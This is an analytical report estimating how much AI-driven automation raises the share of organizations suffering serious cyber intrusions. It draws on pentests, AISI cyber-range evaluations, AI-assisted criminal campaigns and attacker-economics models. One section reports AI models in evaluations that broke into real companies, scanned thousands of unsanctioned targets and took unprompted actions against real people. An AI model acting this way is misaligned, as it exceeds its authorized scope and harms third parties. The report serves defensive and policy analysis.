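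One of CISA's figures is a rate per organization. In 89% of the Coast Guard's assessments, testers cracked password hashes, the scrambled form in which computers store passwords, and gained access to domain administrator accounts, which control practically every Windows machine on a network. Few of these maritime organizations could stop an intruder who had reached the stored passwords from taking over the whole network. This finding may not hold for banks or dental practices.

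Exploiting a flaw in an internet-facing application accounted for less than 10% of the testers' successes, but attackers began 31% of the breaches in Verizon's data by exploiting a flaw. This may be because a tester has to get into one particular organization without crashing anything, so a weak password is the natural first thing to try. A criminal with a working exploit can instead search the whole internet for organizations that have the flaw.

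Patching every KEV would therefore have stopped few of the testers at the first step. Malware protection, which 81% of British businesses have, might not have helped much either, because the testers avoided malware and mostly used tools already installed on the machines. Valid accounts, which had let the testers in, also made up 42% of the successful techniques for keeping access.

### AI agents on a university network

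The most direct comparison of AI agents with human testers took place on the computer science networks of a large research university. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals to look for vulnerabilities among about 8,000 machines and asked them to spend at least ten hours searching. They also ran several AI agents, including ARTEMIS, which they built to let a supervising model delegate work to many others at once.

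| | Ten professionals | Best ARTEMIS setup | Cheaper ARTEMIS setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid vulnerabilities found | 3 to 13 each | 9 | 6 |
| Share of reports that were valid | 75% to 100% | 82% | 55% |
| Cost per hour | About $60 | $59 | $18 |

The best setup beat nine of the ten professionals on a score that combined the severity and technical difficulty of the findings. Most of the other agents did worse than most of the professionals. Two of them refused the task, although their models carried it out when run within ARTEMIS.

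The university scanned its machines every month, set deadlines for fixing flaws, required host firewalls and ran intrusion detection on its more sensitive systems. Yet each of the ten professionals found at least one critical vulnerability that gave them administrator-level or system-level access. They had the advantage of student-level accounts, and five of the network's twelve sections were reachable only through the university's VPN.

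The IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The test therefore shows that serious openings existed, but not that an attacker could have used them without getting caught.

There were probably many more vulnerabilities than the professionals found. They made 69 valid reports covering 49 different vulnerabilities. Eight people reported one of these and six reported another, which leaves only 55 reports for the other 47, so at least 39 vulnerabilities were each reported by only one person.

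The standard Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next finding will be new from the share of findings made by only one tester. Here the estimate is at least 39/69, or 57%. An eleventh professional would probably have found something the first ten missed, so fixing all 49 vulnerabilities would not have closed every way in.

ARTEMIS and the professionals also missed different vulnerabilities. Eight of the ten people found a way to control Windows machines through a graphical web page, which ARTEMIS missed because it could not use graphical interfaces well. ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on when their browsers would not load its login page. When Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed, it found each of them at least once, so its main difficulty seems to have been knowing where to look. The trial used models from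 2025 that have since been replaced by much stronger ones, so its results are best read as a minimum for what agents can now do.

### Simulated companies without a security team

Researchers can repeat a test many times on a simulated network without endangering anyone. AISI built one such network, The Last Ones, in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take over a fictional company. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Anthropic's model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The seven incomplete attempts averaged about 18 steps, just over halfway.

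In later tests, Mythos Preview completed the network in six of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. It also completed a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Each result comes from only ten attempts, so chance could explain much of the difference between them.

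Small changes in a model's reliability at each step have a large effect on its chance of completing a long attack. If a model completes each step with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of completing all 32 steps is *p*³². Raising *p* from about 96.3% to about 98.4% therefore doubles the rate of complete takeovers from 30% to 60%.

The Last Ones has no security team trying to remove the intruder, but the same arithmetic shows how much one could matter. Suppose a team had a 5% chance of noticing and ejecting the model at each step. The model would get through all 32 steps without being ejected only about 19% of the time (0.95³²), and its completion rate would fall from 60% to about 12%. Even weak monitoring has many chances to stop a long attack, though real alerts are not independent and a fast agent may finish before anyone reads them.

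AISI also gave the model explicit instructions and access to the network, so the results mostly concern what happens after initial access. A real intruder doesn't know whether the network contains a complete path to the goal. AISI's Zero Energy network, which both of OpenAI's Astra models solved, is closer to a real firm in this respect because its designers didn't plant a way in. But it is still one invented company and lacks the forgotten servers and former employees' accounts that real companies accumulate.

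AISI staff tried a more realistic target, spending two weeks using AI models to search a test copy of AISI's own cloud platform for configuration mistakes. They found and fixed several real problems. This shows that even an organization that studies AI-driven attacks can overlook weaknesses that current models find, although the staff were working with the models and not simulating an attack.

### An attacker who moved on from hard targets

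Criminal campaigns lack the controls of a test, but they show how attacks fare against real organizations that haven't been warned. In *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group, who broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. AWS could follow the campaign closely because the attacker had left plans, tools and victims' data on a publicly accessible server.

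The attacker got in through firewall administration pages that the owners had left open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second factor. The attacker did not exploit any flaw in the firewalls themselves, and used at least two commercial AI services to write tools, plan attacks and sort through stolen data. At several organizations, the intrusion exposed the complete database of user credentials, and the attacker tried to reach backup systems, which often precedes ransomware.

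The attacker mostly failed to break into better-defended targets and moved on to others. According to the attacker's own notes, attacks repeatedly failed because the target had installed the patch, closed the relevant service or run a version without the flaw. AWS judges that the attacker had low to medium skill and could not adapt when the AI's plan failed.

Some organizations defended poorly against one step of an attack but well against the next. In the notes on one confirmed victim, the attacker described important systems as "well-protected", although the first break-in had succeeded.

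This campaign fits the definition of modest automated uplift almost exactly, because AI added speed and volume but did not find new flaws or provide elite skill. AWS says that attacks on this scale would previously have required a much larger and more skilled team. AWS bases this judgement on experience, but nobody can observe how many firewalls the same person would have reached without AI.

### Most AI-assisted attackers used familiar techniques

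Verizon and Anthropic examined a much larger group of attackers, the 793 users Anthropic had banned for seeking help with malicious hacking between March 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic matched their activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques that also lists which known malware uses each one.

The median user sought help with 15 techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50. The median observation of AI-assisted malware development involved a technique that 55 malicious programs or hacking tools in the catalog already used. Fewer than 2.5% of observations involved a technique with at most one known example. Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of the users as a high or critical risk.

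The sample covers only the customers one company caught, and the most skilled attackers are probably better at avoiding detection or run models on their own computers. The researchers also sorted every observation into existing categories, so they could not identify an entirely new technique. The study period ended before the much stronger models of spring 2026 and later came out.

Verizon concludes that AI is mainly automating and scaling techniques that defenders already know how to detect. Familiar techniques can still do serious damage, as the firewall campaign showed. Knowing how to detect an attack protects only organizations that monitor for it, and fewer than half of British businesses report any monitoring.

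Verizon also looked at whether AI help has changed how breaches begin. Of the initial-access techniques users sought AI help with, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting flaws. Phishing's share of actual breaches has barely moved in recent years. Verizon takes this as a sign that AI help may not have raised phishing's success rate. That inference is weak, because phishing's share would also stay level if AI made every kind of attack more successful to the same degree.

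### Companies that AI models attacked by accident

In 2026, several AI models broke into real companies during tests that should have been confined to simulations. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company's models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

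| Model | How a real company became the target | What the model reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | The company had the same name as the fictional target | Credentials and a database with several hundred rows of real data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The company's malware scanner ran a malicious package that the model had published | Credentials, then more of the company's systems |
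| An internal research model | The model scanned about 9,000 targets after failing to reach the fictional one | One company's internet-facing application |

In September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the seven runs, a single model worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

The break-ins took little skill. Anthropic says the models in the first three incidents used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and pages that required no login, and did not find or exploit any complex vulnerability. These incidents are therefore better evidence of weak defences than of the models' full abilities. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusions, although the earliest of the three incidents dated from April.

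How each company became a target affects what its case shows about other companies. The research model scanned thousands of targets and broke into one it found to be weak, so its success shows only that at least one was an easy target. The company targeted because of a coincidence of names is much closer to a random choice, since a company's name has nothing to do with its security. All four Opus 4.7 runs got into that company, which would be alarming if the company were typical. However, Anthropic was looking for cases of unauthorized access, so a company that kept a model out might never have appeared in its report.

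The security company, by contrast, was exposed by its own security work. It automatically installed new software packages to check them for malware, and Anthropic believes that its scanner treated packages from that public source as safe to install. Greater maturity in this respect created an exposure that less mature organizations don't have, since a business such as a bakery would never have run the package.

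Meta has confirmed a similar incident (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026), and so has Google (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, 2026). These incidents are further evidence that current models can hack ordinary companies, but they don't show how many other companies would have been hacked if the models had attacked them.

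The incidents are not independent either. One outside partner built all four of Anthropic's faulty tests, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* cites the outlet's earlier reporting, which linked breaches at three AI labs to a single vendor. The number of incidents therefore depends heavily on how often test environments leaked.

### Successes without a count of attempts

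Most of this evidence includes the number of successful attacks but not the number of attempts, so we can't calculate a success rate from it. AWS reports that the attacker got into more than 600 firewalls, but not how many the attacker tried. The success rate would be about 10% if the attacker tried 6,000 firewalls, and about 0.1% if the attacker tried 600,000. The 600 figure also counts devices rather than organizations, and AWS found clusters of devices that seemed to belong to a single organization or service provider.

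The available denominators don't give the success rate of serious attacks on real companies. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review broke into a real company, or about 1 in 23,500, but nearly all of the other runs never attacked one, so this rate measures how rarely tests went wrong in this way. The research model scanned 9,000 targets and compromised one company, but that ratio isn't a success rate either, because scanning a target isn't a serious attempt to break in and the model stopped once it realized that its victim was real.

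iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 attempts by seven models in AISI's July tests. According to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, the models attacked real people and organizations, but AISI knew of no resulting harm. The 8% of attempts with unsanctioned actions shows how often the models misbehaved, but not how many of their targets could have withstood a sustained attack.

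Even a complete record can mislead if it counts the wrong thing. When *n* out of *n* randomly chosen attempts succeed, the lowest success rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is:

lower limit = 0.05^(1/n)

All ten professionals who tested the university network found a critical vulnerability. If they were typical of their profession, at least 74% of similar testers would succeed on that network. But the trial covered only one university, so the lower limit for the share of similar universities where testers would succeed is 5%. Having a hundred more professionals test the same network would not change that limit.

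The formula also shows that a small sample can be useful. If researchers picked five organizations at random from a group, gave the same attacker the same time at each, and all five fell, the lower limit would be 55%, enough to conclude that more than half of the group would fall to that attacker in that time. The difficult part is getting permission from the organizations picked, since those that refuse may well have the weakest defences.

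## Why are most exposed systems never broken into?

Many more organizations have weaknesses that attackers could reach than have had a known break-in. In a typical month, almost 40% of the organizations that Moody's rated had a known exploited vulnerability (KEV) at least 45 days old. Among companies insured through Marsh McLennan, the incident rate was 2.35% a year. The two populations differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

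The effect of automation depends on why most exposed systems have no known break-in. If attackers skip most weak targets because attacks cost too much, cheaper attacks would put those targets in danger. Cheaper attacks would change much less if attackers already have more victims than they can make money from. A third possibility is that many break-ins have gone unnoticed.

### An attack has to pay on average

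*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) starts from a similar puzzle about individuals. In one survey, 90% of people reused passwords, yet estimates put the share of people whose accounts were hijacked each year below 5%.

Security advice often assumes that an attacker will find and use a target's weakest point. Florêncio and Herley, both of Microsoft Research, point out that two billion internet users cannot each have an attacker who does that. They assume instead that attackers want only money and try huge numbers of people at once, without knowing in advance who is weak or worth robbing. An attack is then profitable only if:

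(1 − s) × Σ pᵢGᵢ > C(N)

Here N is the number of people the attacker targets, pᵢ is the chance that the attack works on person i, and Gᵢ is what the attacker would gain from that person. The chance that a bank or other service stops the theft is s, and C(N) is the cost of targeting all N people. The gains from successful attempts have to cover the cost of the failed ones too.

Suppose 1% of people use their dog's name as their bank password, and an automated search can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. If these three things are independent, the attack works on one person in a million. If 100 attackers try it, they all get into the same accounts and share the money, so each can expect the equivalent of one account per 100 million people tried. People with this weak password are safe because too few others have it to make the attack worthwhile.

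The same reasoning can apply to firms. Suppose one firm in 500 has a weakness worth $10,000 to a criminal, and testing for it costs $30 per firm. Testing 500 firms costs $15,000 and earns $10,000, so nobody does it. If automation halves the cost of a test, testing 500 firms costs $7,500, and every firm with that weakness becomes a target at once.

Florêncio and Herley offer the model as an explanation and do not test it against attackers' actual costs and earnings. They also deliberately leave out companies, as well as attackers who want one particular victim. Their assumption that attackers choose victims blindly is less plausible for companies, whose revenue is often public and whose servers anyone can scan.

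### Working on each victim is expensive

Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, compares two kinds of attacker. One uses a scalable attack such as spam, where reaching twice as many people costs much less than twice as much. The other puts effort into each victim, so twice as many victims cost twice as much. Each attacker's income is the number of people reached (N) times the share who succumb (Y) times the average value of a victim (V). The targeted attacker earns at least as much for the same cost only if:

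Y(targeted) / Y(mass) ≥ [N(mass) / N(targeted)] × [V(mass) / V(targeted)]

One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. An attacker who spent an hour on each person could reach only 386 people with $2,800 of minimum-wage work. The spam campaign sent about 900,000 emails for each of those people. In a phishing experiment, personalized messages fooled 72% of recipients and generic ones 16%, a difference of only 4.5 times. If personal effort helped no more than that here, the targeted attacker would have to make about 200,000 times as much from each victim to match the spam campaign's earnings.

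The targeted attacker's position is less hopeless than this comparison suggests, because the spam almost never worked. Its success rate was about 8 in 100 million, which produced 28 sales at $100 each. A targeted attacker who also made $100 per victim would need to succeed with 28 of 386 people, or 7%, to earn as much. Herley accepts that such low success rates leave the targeted attacker a chance, but thinks it more promising to pursue victims worth far more than average. That requires wealth to be concentrated and visible. Fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, so an attacker who works by hand should ignore almost everyone. Company revenue is concentrated and visible, which may be one reason recorded breach rates rise with company size.

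Profitable targets are also hard to identify. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, supposes that a fraction d of targets would be profitable and that an attacker needs a fraction T of attacks to succeed. The attacker must then find an observable sign that is about T/d times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. If one target in 10,000 is profitable and one attack in 20 must succeed, the ratio must be about 500. For comparison, a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times as common among people with breast cancer as among those without it.

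This obstacle is much smaller for ransomware gangs if many firms are both weak and able to pay. If one firm in 100 were profitable to attack, the required ratio would fall from 500 to 5. Automation can also lower the ratio. If attempts cost a tenth as much, an attacker needs only one success in 200, which cuts the ratio from 500 to 50.

### Why attackers reuse a few exploits

The work-averse attacker model concerns the choice of flaw instead of the choice of victim. In the version by Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, developing an exploit has a large one-off cost, while continuing to use an old one costs almost nothing. Owners gradually patch, so the old exploit earns less over time. The attacker develops a new one only when that becomes worthwhile, after a time:

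T* = (1/δ) × ln[C/r − (δ / (λ + δ)) × M]

C is the cost of the new exploit, r is the revenue per machine, λ is the rate at which owners patch, δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income, and M is the number of additional machines that the new exploit would reach. The attacker waits longer when the new exploit is expensive and less time when it reaches many additional machines. Exploiting a second flaw in a program version that the attacker can already exploit adds almost no machines, so the model predicts that mass attackers will mostly use one exploit per version.

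Under this formula, if automation halves C, attackers will introduce the new exploit at least ln(2)/δ sooner, which is 69 days if they discount future income by 1% a day. If C falls far enough, they don't have to wait and can use any flaw they like.

Allodi and colleagues tested the model on up to three years of attack records from more than a million computers running Symantec's security software. In pairs of successive attacks, the second usually used the same flaw as the first, and a new flaw became the more likely choice only after about 800 days. An earlier paper, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), similarly found that an exploit lasted about two years before another replaced it.

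The prediction of one exploit per version was less accurate. It held for browser plug-ins, but the results for server software were mixed. A single pair of flaws reversed the order for Internet Explorer. The exploit code for the second flaw was almost a copy of the code for the first, so it took almost no work to develop. That explanation fits the model, but the researchers found it only after seeing the exception.

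The records are also old, collected in 2013, and include only attacks that Symantec recognized. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of people able to write exploits could produce the same pattern, but they doubt this explanation because many sellers compete in underground markets. The two explanations have similar implications for predicting the effects of AI, since automation could relieve a shortage of skill as well as reduce the work required.

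If attackers still behave this way, a server with ten open flaws in one program may be hardly more likely to suffer a mass attack than a server with only one. Counts of open flaws would then overstate the current danger from mass attacks, though each extra flaw gives attackers another option if exploits become easier to obtain.

### Attackers use about 1% of published flaws

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) and Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) compare the number of newly published flaws with the number that attackers used. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports similar counts by Cisco Talos, a threat-research group, for Microsoft's monthly updates.

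| Flaws | Published | Exploited | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws, first half of 2026 (VulnCheck) | About 35,000, implied by the ratio | 495 | 1.4% |
| All flaws, first half of 2026 (Flashpoint) | 21,667 | 239 | 1.1% |
| Microsoft's September 2026 release (Hinton) | 975 | 3 | 0.3% |
| Microsoft's October 2026 release (Hinton) | 1,415 | 1 | 0.07% |
| Flaws that AI helped to find (VulnCheck) | 1,061 | 14 | 1.3% |

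The first two ratios do not measure the share of new flaws that attackers will eventually use, because many of the exploited flaws were published in earlier years and attackers may yet use some of this year's. The Microsoft figures cover only exploitation known around the time of release.

VulnCheck concludes that attackers are no more likely to use a flaw because AI found it. But the 1.3% rate for AI-discovered flaws is based on only 14 cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%. The comparison with 1.4% is also loose, because that figure includes attacks on old flaws. Attackers used only about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, or 0.6% of the number published. If most of the AI-discovered flaws were only a few weeks old, 1.3% would be a high rate. VulnCheck also notes that Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from its Project Glasswing. Of these, 126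 had become published CVEs and attackers had used one. Most of the others were not yet public, so the lack of attacks on them is weak evidence that they are harmless.

Attackers can use more flaws even as the ratio of exploited to published flaws falls. VulnCheck's ratio halved from 2.7% in late 2023, but its number of exploited flaws rose 10% in the latest six months. According to Hinton, additions to CISA's catalog rose 37% in a year while published flaws rose 105%. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports from Google's study that exploitation grew by almost 100%. These figures use different lists and periods, but all point to growth from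 a small base.

Attackers can be quick to exploit the few flaws they choose. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes the figure in its title from the security company Rapid7. VulnCheck's median delay is 80 days, down from 120 in 2025, and its list includes many flaws that were years old when the first evidence of attacks appeared.

Attempted attacks are extremely common. GreyNoise's *2026 State of the Edge Report* (2026) counts 2.97 billion malicious sessions in the second half of 2025, or 212 a second, recorded by the company's decoy machines. Even if GreyNoise had 10,000 decoys, each would have received one about every 47 seconds. Most exposed machines have therefore probably faced many attacks, but with a limited set of methods.

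Attackers favour simple methods. In GreyNoise's *Mass Internet Exploitation Report 2025* (2025), a 2018 flaw in home routers drew attempts from the most IP addresses. Attackers also kept using a 2017 flaw in PHPUnit, a tool for testing web software. Exploiting that flaw takes a single ordinary web request. A few operators can produce much of this traffic. For one 2025 flaw, GreyNoise (2026) traced 56% of the attempts to two addresses.

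### What remains to be done after finding a flaw

Attackers often don't exploit a flaw even when exploit code for it has been published. Flashpoint found public or working exploit code for 19% of the flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026, or about 4,100. Even if all 239 exploited flaws were among them, attackers exploited only 6% of the flaws with available code. VulnCheck (2026) counted more than 14,400 exploits for flaws published in 2025 and attributes much of the growth in exploits to AI-generated code, some of which does not work.

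| What the attacker needs | Why it is difficult | Does automation make it cheaper? |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable exploit | Code that works on one machine may fail on another | Yes, especially for published flaws |
| Suitable victims | Many targets are well defended or have little to take | Yes, by scanning and sorting them |
| Control of the network | The attacker has to explore, gain privileges and avoid notice | Yes where defences are weak, less where staff respond |
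| An agreement to pay | Most ransomware victims refuse | Partly, since software can write messages but cannot make a victim pay |
| Usable money | Banks reverse transfers, and intermediaries are scarce | Little |
| Avoiding arrest | More victims leave more evidence and attract more police attention | Little, and a larger campaign may increase the risk |

The last column is a judgement, and the evidence is better for some rows than others. AI models have completed long attacks on simulated networks, so work inside a network is clearly becoming easier. There is much less evidence about negotiation, payment and arrest, and the economic models have no separate term for the risk of prison.

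Access alone can be worth very little. Herley cites a market that paid $100 to $180 for every thousand hijacked computers in rich countries, or less than 20 cents each. Thieves with bank passwords needed "money mules", people who accept a reversible transfer and send the money on in a form the bank cannot recall. Each mule could be used only once or twice, so the supply of mules limited the business more than the supply of passwords. Ransomware avoids this problem because the victim sends the money, though the gang must still turn it into something it can spend.

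When attackers automate one step, the time the other steps take still limits how many victims they can handle. Suppose a gang spends 100 hours on each ransomware victim: 20 getting in, 50 working inside the network, and 30 negotiating and moving money. If software did all the work of getting in, the gang could handle 25% more victims. If it also did nine-tenths of the work inside the network, the total would fall to 35 hours per victim, and the gang could handle almost three times the original number. Even if both steps took no time, the gang could handle only 3.3 times the original number, because negotiating and moving money would still take 30 hours per victim.

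### How many break-ins go unnoticed?

Some exposed systems that appear untouched have already been broken into. An attacker can use a hijacked router to hide the origin of other attacks without doing its owner any obvious harm. GreyNoise (2026) observed a network of hijacked home devices grow from 2,000 to 300,000 addresses in 72 days. In October 2026, an attacker had taken over organizations' Check Point security devices and was using them to relay attacks, and GreyNoise (2026) was helping to notify the affected organizations. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) describes state-backed groups that enter telecommunications and cloud networks to stay there for a long time.

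Other intruders may hold access until they can use or sell it. That delay explains only a small part of the gap. If 2% of firms have a recorded break-in each year and intruders wait six months on average before acting, about 1% of firms have a waiting intruder at any given time (0.02 × 0.5). The average wait would have to be 19 years for that share to reach 38%. Hidden intruders could account for most of the gap only if the great majority never did anything their victims noticed. This is plausible for intruders in home routers, but harder to believe for criminals who break into companies for money.

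Break-ins also tend to cluster on the same machines. Florêncio and Herley cite a study in which 71.8% of computers infected with the unwanted program eZula had at least one other infection. A large number of undetected infections could therefore involve far fewer systems.

### Do labour costs or demand limit attacks?

One view is that only attackers' labour costs protect the weak systems that nobody has broken into. In the ransomware example, the attacker spends 100 hours on each victim at $50 an hour, or $5,000. If three victims in ten pay, each payment must exceed about $16,700 for the attacker to profit. Cutting the work to 35 hours lowers that minimum to about $5,800. If victims pay 1.3% of their revenue, the median initial demand in Verizon's earlier analysis, the smallest firm worth attacking would then have $450,000 in revenue instead of $1.3 million. Small firms that are now unprofitable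 to attack would lose that protection.

The opposing view is that attackers already have more weak targets than they need. If so, cheaper break-ins would mainly lower the price of access. The money-mule shortage supports this view, as do reports cited by Florêncio and Herley that stolen credentials sold for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts. VulnCheck's finding that the number of flaws attacked within a month of publication has stayed near 200 since 2024 also supports it, because attackers have had many more flaws to choose from.

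Ransomware fits the labour view better. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* (2026) shows that posts on gangs' leak sites rose from 6,034 to 8,835 in a year, while the number of active groups rose from 102 to 140. If demand had fixed the total number of victims, more groups should have meant fewer victims each. Instead, posts per group rose slightly, from 59 to 63. This is roughly what we would expect if each group could handle only a certain number of victims and new groups could easily find more. The evidence is only suggestive, because leak sites are an unreliable count of victims and one gang can split into several names. A sharp rise in victims per group, especially among small firms, would be a stronger sign that automation is removing the labour limit.

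## What share of systems would fall to modest automated uplift?

A rough calculation suggests that modest automated uplift would raise the share of large organizations suffering a serious intrusion each year from about 1% to about 2%. Three of the four main numbers in the calculation are guesses, so defensible assumptions also allow results well under 1% or above 15%. The published models described below estimate attacks, money or insurance losses, and none directly measures the share of organizations that would become victims.

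### The scenario

Suppose that for one year attackers have software that finds targets, adapts published exploits, tries stolen passwords and does routine work inside a network. They rely on known flaws, weak credentials and common techniques, without new zero-days or elite skill. Defenders behave as they did in 2025. An organization falls if an intruder gets far enough to encrypt its files or steal data whose loss would do serious damage. Hijacking a web server without getting that far does not count.

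Excluding zero-days still leaves much of the risk to companies. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cites Google's count of 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, and argues that known flaws, slow patching and exposed business software remain central to the intrusions companies suffer.

The boundary of the modest-uplift scenario is less clear for obscure software. Attackers now concentrate on popular products, but *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that cheaper exploits could make rarely used programs worth attacking too. Attacks on these programs belong in the scenario if the flaw is already public, but not if the AI had to discover it.

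"What share would fall" can refer to three different quantities:

- the exposed share, meaning organizations with a weakness that an attacker could reach
- the share that could fall, meaning those where one serious attempt would succeed
- the share that would fall, meaning those where someone makes that attempt within the year and succeeds.

In the middle case calculated below, 400 of every 1,000 organizations are exposed, 26 could fall, and 13 would fall. Treating all 400 as expected victims would overstate the number of victims about thirtyfold.

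### What published models estimate

The closest estimate comes from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a paper from SaferAI, which works on managing AI risks. The paper models nine kinds of attack. For each, it multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success.

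One of the nine is very close to this scenario. Gangs of about ten people use known flaws to enter firms with 75 to 250 employees, then steal data and encrypt files. The firms generally do the basics of security well. Murray and colleagues set the values for attacks without AI from published reports and their own judgement, and an outside expert reviewed them. The values below for attacks with AI come from language models that played five kinds of security expert.

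| Most likely value | No useful AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gain higher privileges | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Explore the network | 85% | 81% | 81% |
| Move to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Collect data | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | 93% | 93% |
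| Copy the data out | 85% | 91% | 91% |
| Encrypt files | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| All nine steps | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Successful attacks per year | 128 | 280 | 620 |

The totals in the two AI columns come from multiplying the most likely values, as Murray and colleagues do for the column without AI. By this calculation, AI multiplies the number of successful attacks by 2.2 or 4.9. Their full simulation gives wide ranges around such values. Nine human experts they asked about this scenario expected much larger increases in total damage, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

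The model leaves out any response by defenders. It also covers only ten gangs using one method, so dividing 620 attacks by the number of firms would give a misleadingly small share. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates harm in dollars, starting from about $500 billion a year in global cybercrime damage, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. In this estimate, AI increases the number of attacks and makes less skilled attackers more likely to succeed. For their central case, a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, they calculate that keeping the extra harm below $1 billion a year would require cutting attackers' access to about 1.5% of what a public release would allow. That implies that a public release would cause roughly $67 billion of extra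 harm a year, or 13% of the starting figure.

Anterola and colleagues chose the model's values themselves, as illustrations. A dollar total is also a poor guide to the number of victims, since $67 billion could be a million losses of $67,000 or a thousand losses of $67 million. They do report that AI models already solve about 93% of Cybench, one of the two benchmarks behind SaferAI's estimates, so the last column of the table is probably closer to today's models than the middle one.

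Insurers' models have a related limit. Their loss figures combine more frequent claims with more expensive ones, so they do not show how many more firms had an incident. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, forecasts how far cyber insurers' loss ratio, the share of premiums they pay out in claims, will exceed their plans. Its *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) puts the chance of a 10-point rise at 25%, of a 20-point rise at 10%, and of a 30-point rise in the low single digits. For an insurer that planned to pay out half its premiums, a 10-point rise means claims costing 20% more than expected. CyberCube says that US loss ratios did rise by an average of 30 points in 2019, as ransomware for hire spread and a serious Windows flaw called BlueKeep became public.

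None of these models can yet be tested against records of past breaches. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) examined whether AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms were becoming more harmful, but gave no answer because no available source breaks down the sector's breaches by how much AI was involved.

### A bounded estimate

The share of organizations that would fall through an old known flaw in one year is the product of four factors:

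share that would fall = exposed × access × harm × attempt

| Factor | Basis | Low | Middle | High | Result if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed: has a KEV visible from outside | Measured | 25% | 40% | 60% | 0.8% to 2.0% |
| Access: a serious attempt gets in | Assumed | 25% | 60% | 90% | 0.6% to 2.0% |
| Harm: access leads to serious damage | Assumed | 5% | 11% | 30% | 0.6% to 3.6% |
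| Attempt: someone seriously tries that year | Assumed | 10% | 50% | 100% | 0.3% to 2.6% |
| **Could fall** (first three factors) | | 0.3% | 2.6% | 16% | |
| **Would fall** (all four factors) | | 0.03% | 1.3% | 16% | |

The exposed share comes from Moody's, which found that in a typical month close to 40% of the organizations it rates had a KEV at least 45 days old. The low value includes only organizations with a KEV more than a year old, and the high value includes those with any visible KEV during 2025.

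The range for access comes from SaferAI. Murray and colleagues based it on reasoning about typical defences, not on a measured success rate for exploits. The 11% for harm is their 6.4% chance of completing all nine steps divided by the 60% chance of getting in. The high value for harm is 30% because the gangs they model must both steal data and encrypt files, although either alone can do serious damage.

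The chance of an attempt can be estimated from today's incidents. Companies insured through Marsh McLennan had an incident rate of 2.35% a year, and 31% of the breaches in Verizon's data began with an exploited flaw. Multiplying the two gives about 0.7% of organizations a year. If 2.6% of organizations could fall to a single attempt, about 28% of those exposed organizations must face a serious attempt each year. Suppose automation doubles the number of attempts and they land at random. Some organizations would face two, so the share facing at least one would less than double, to 1 − 0.72² = 48% (rounded to 50% in the table).

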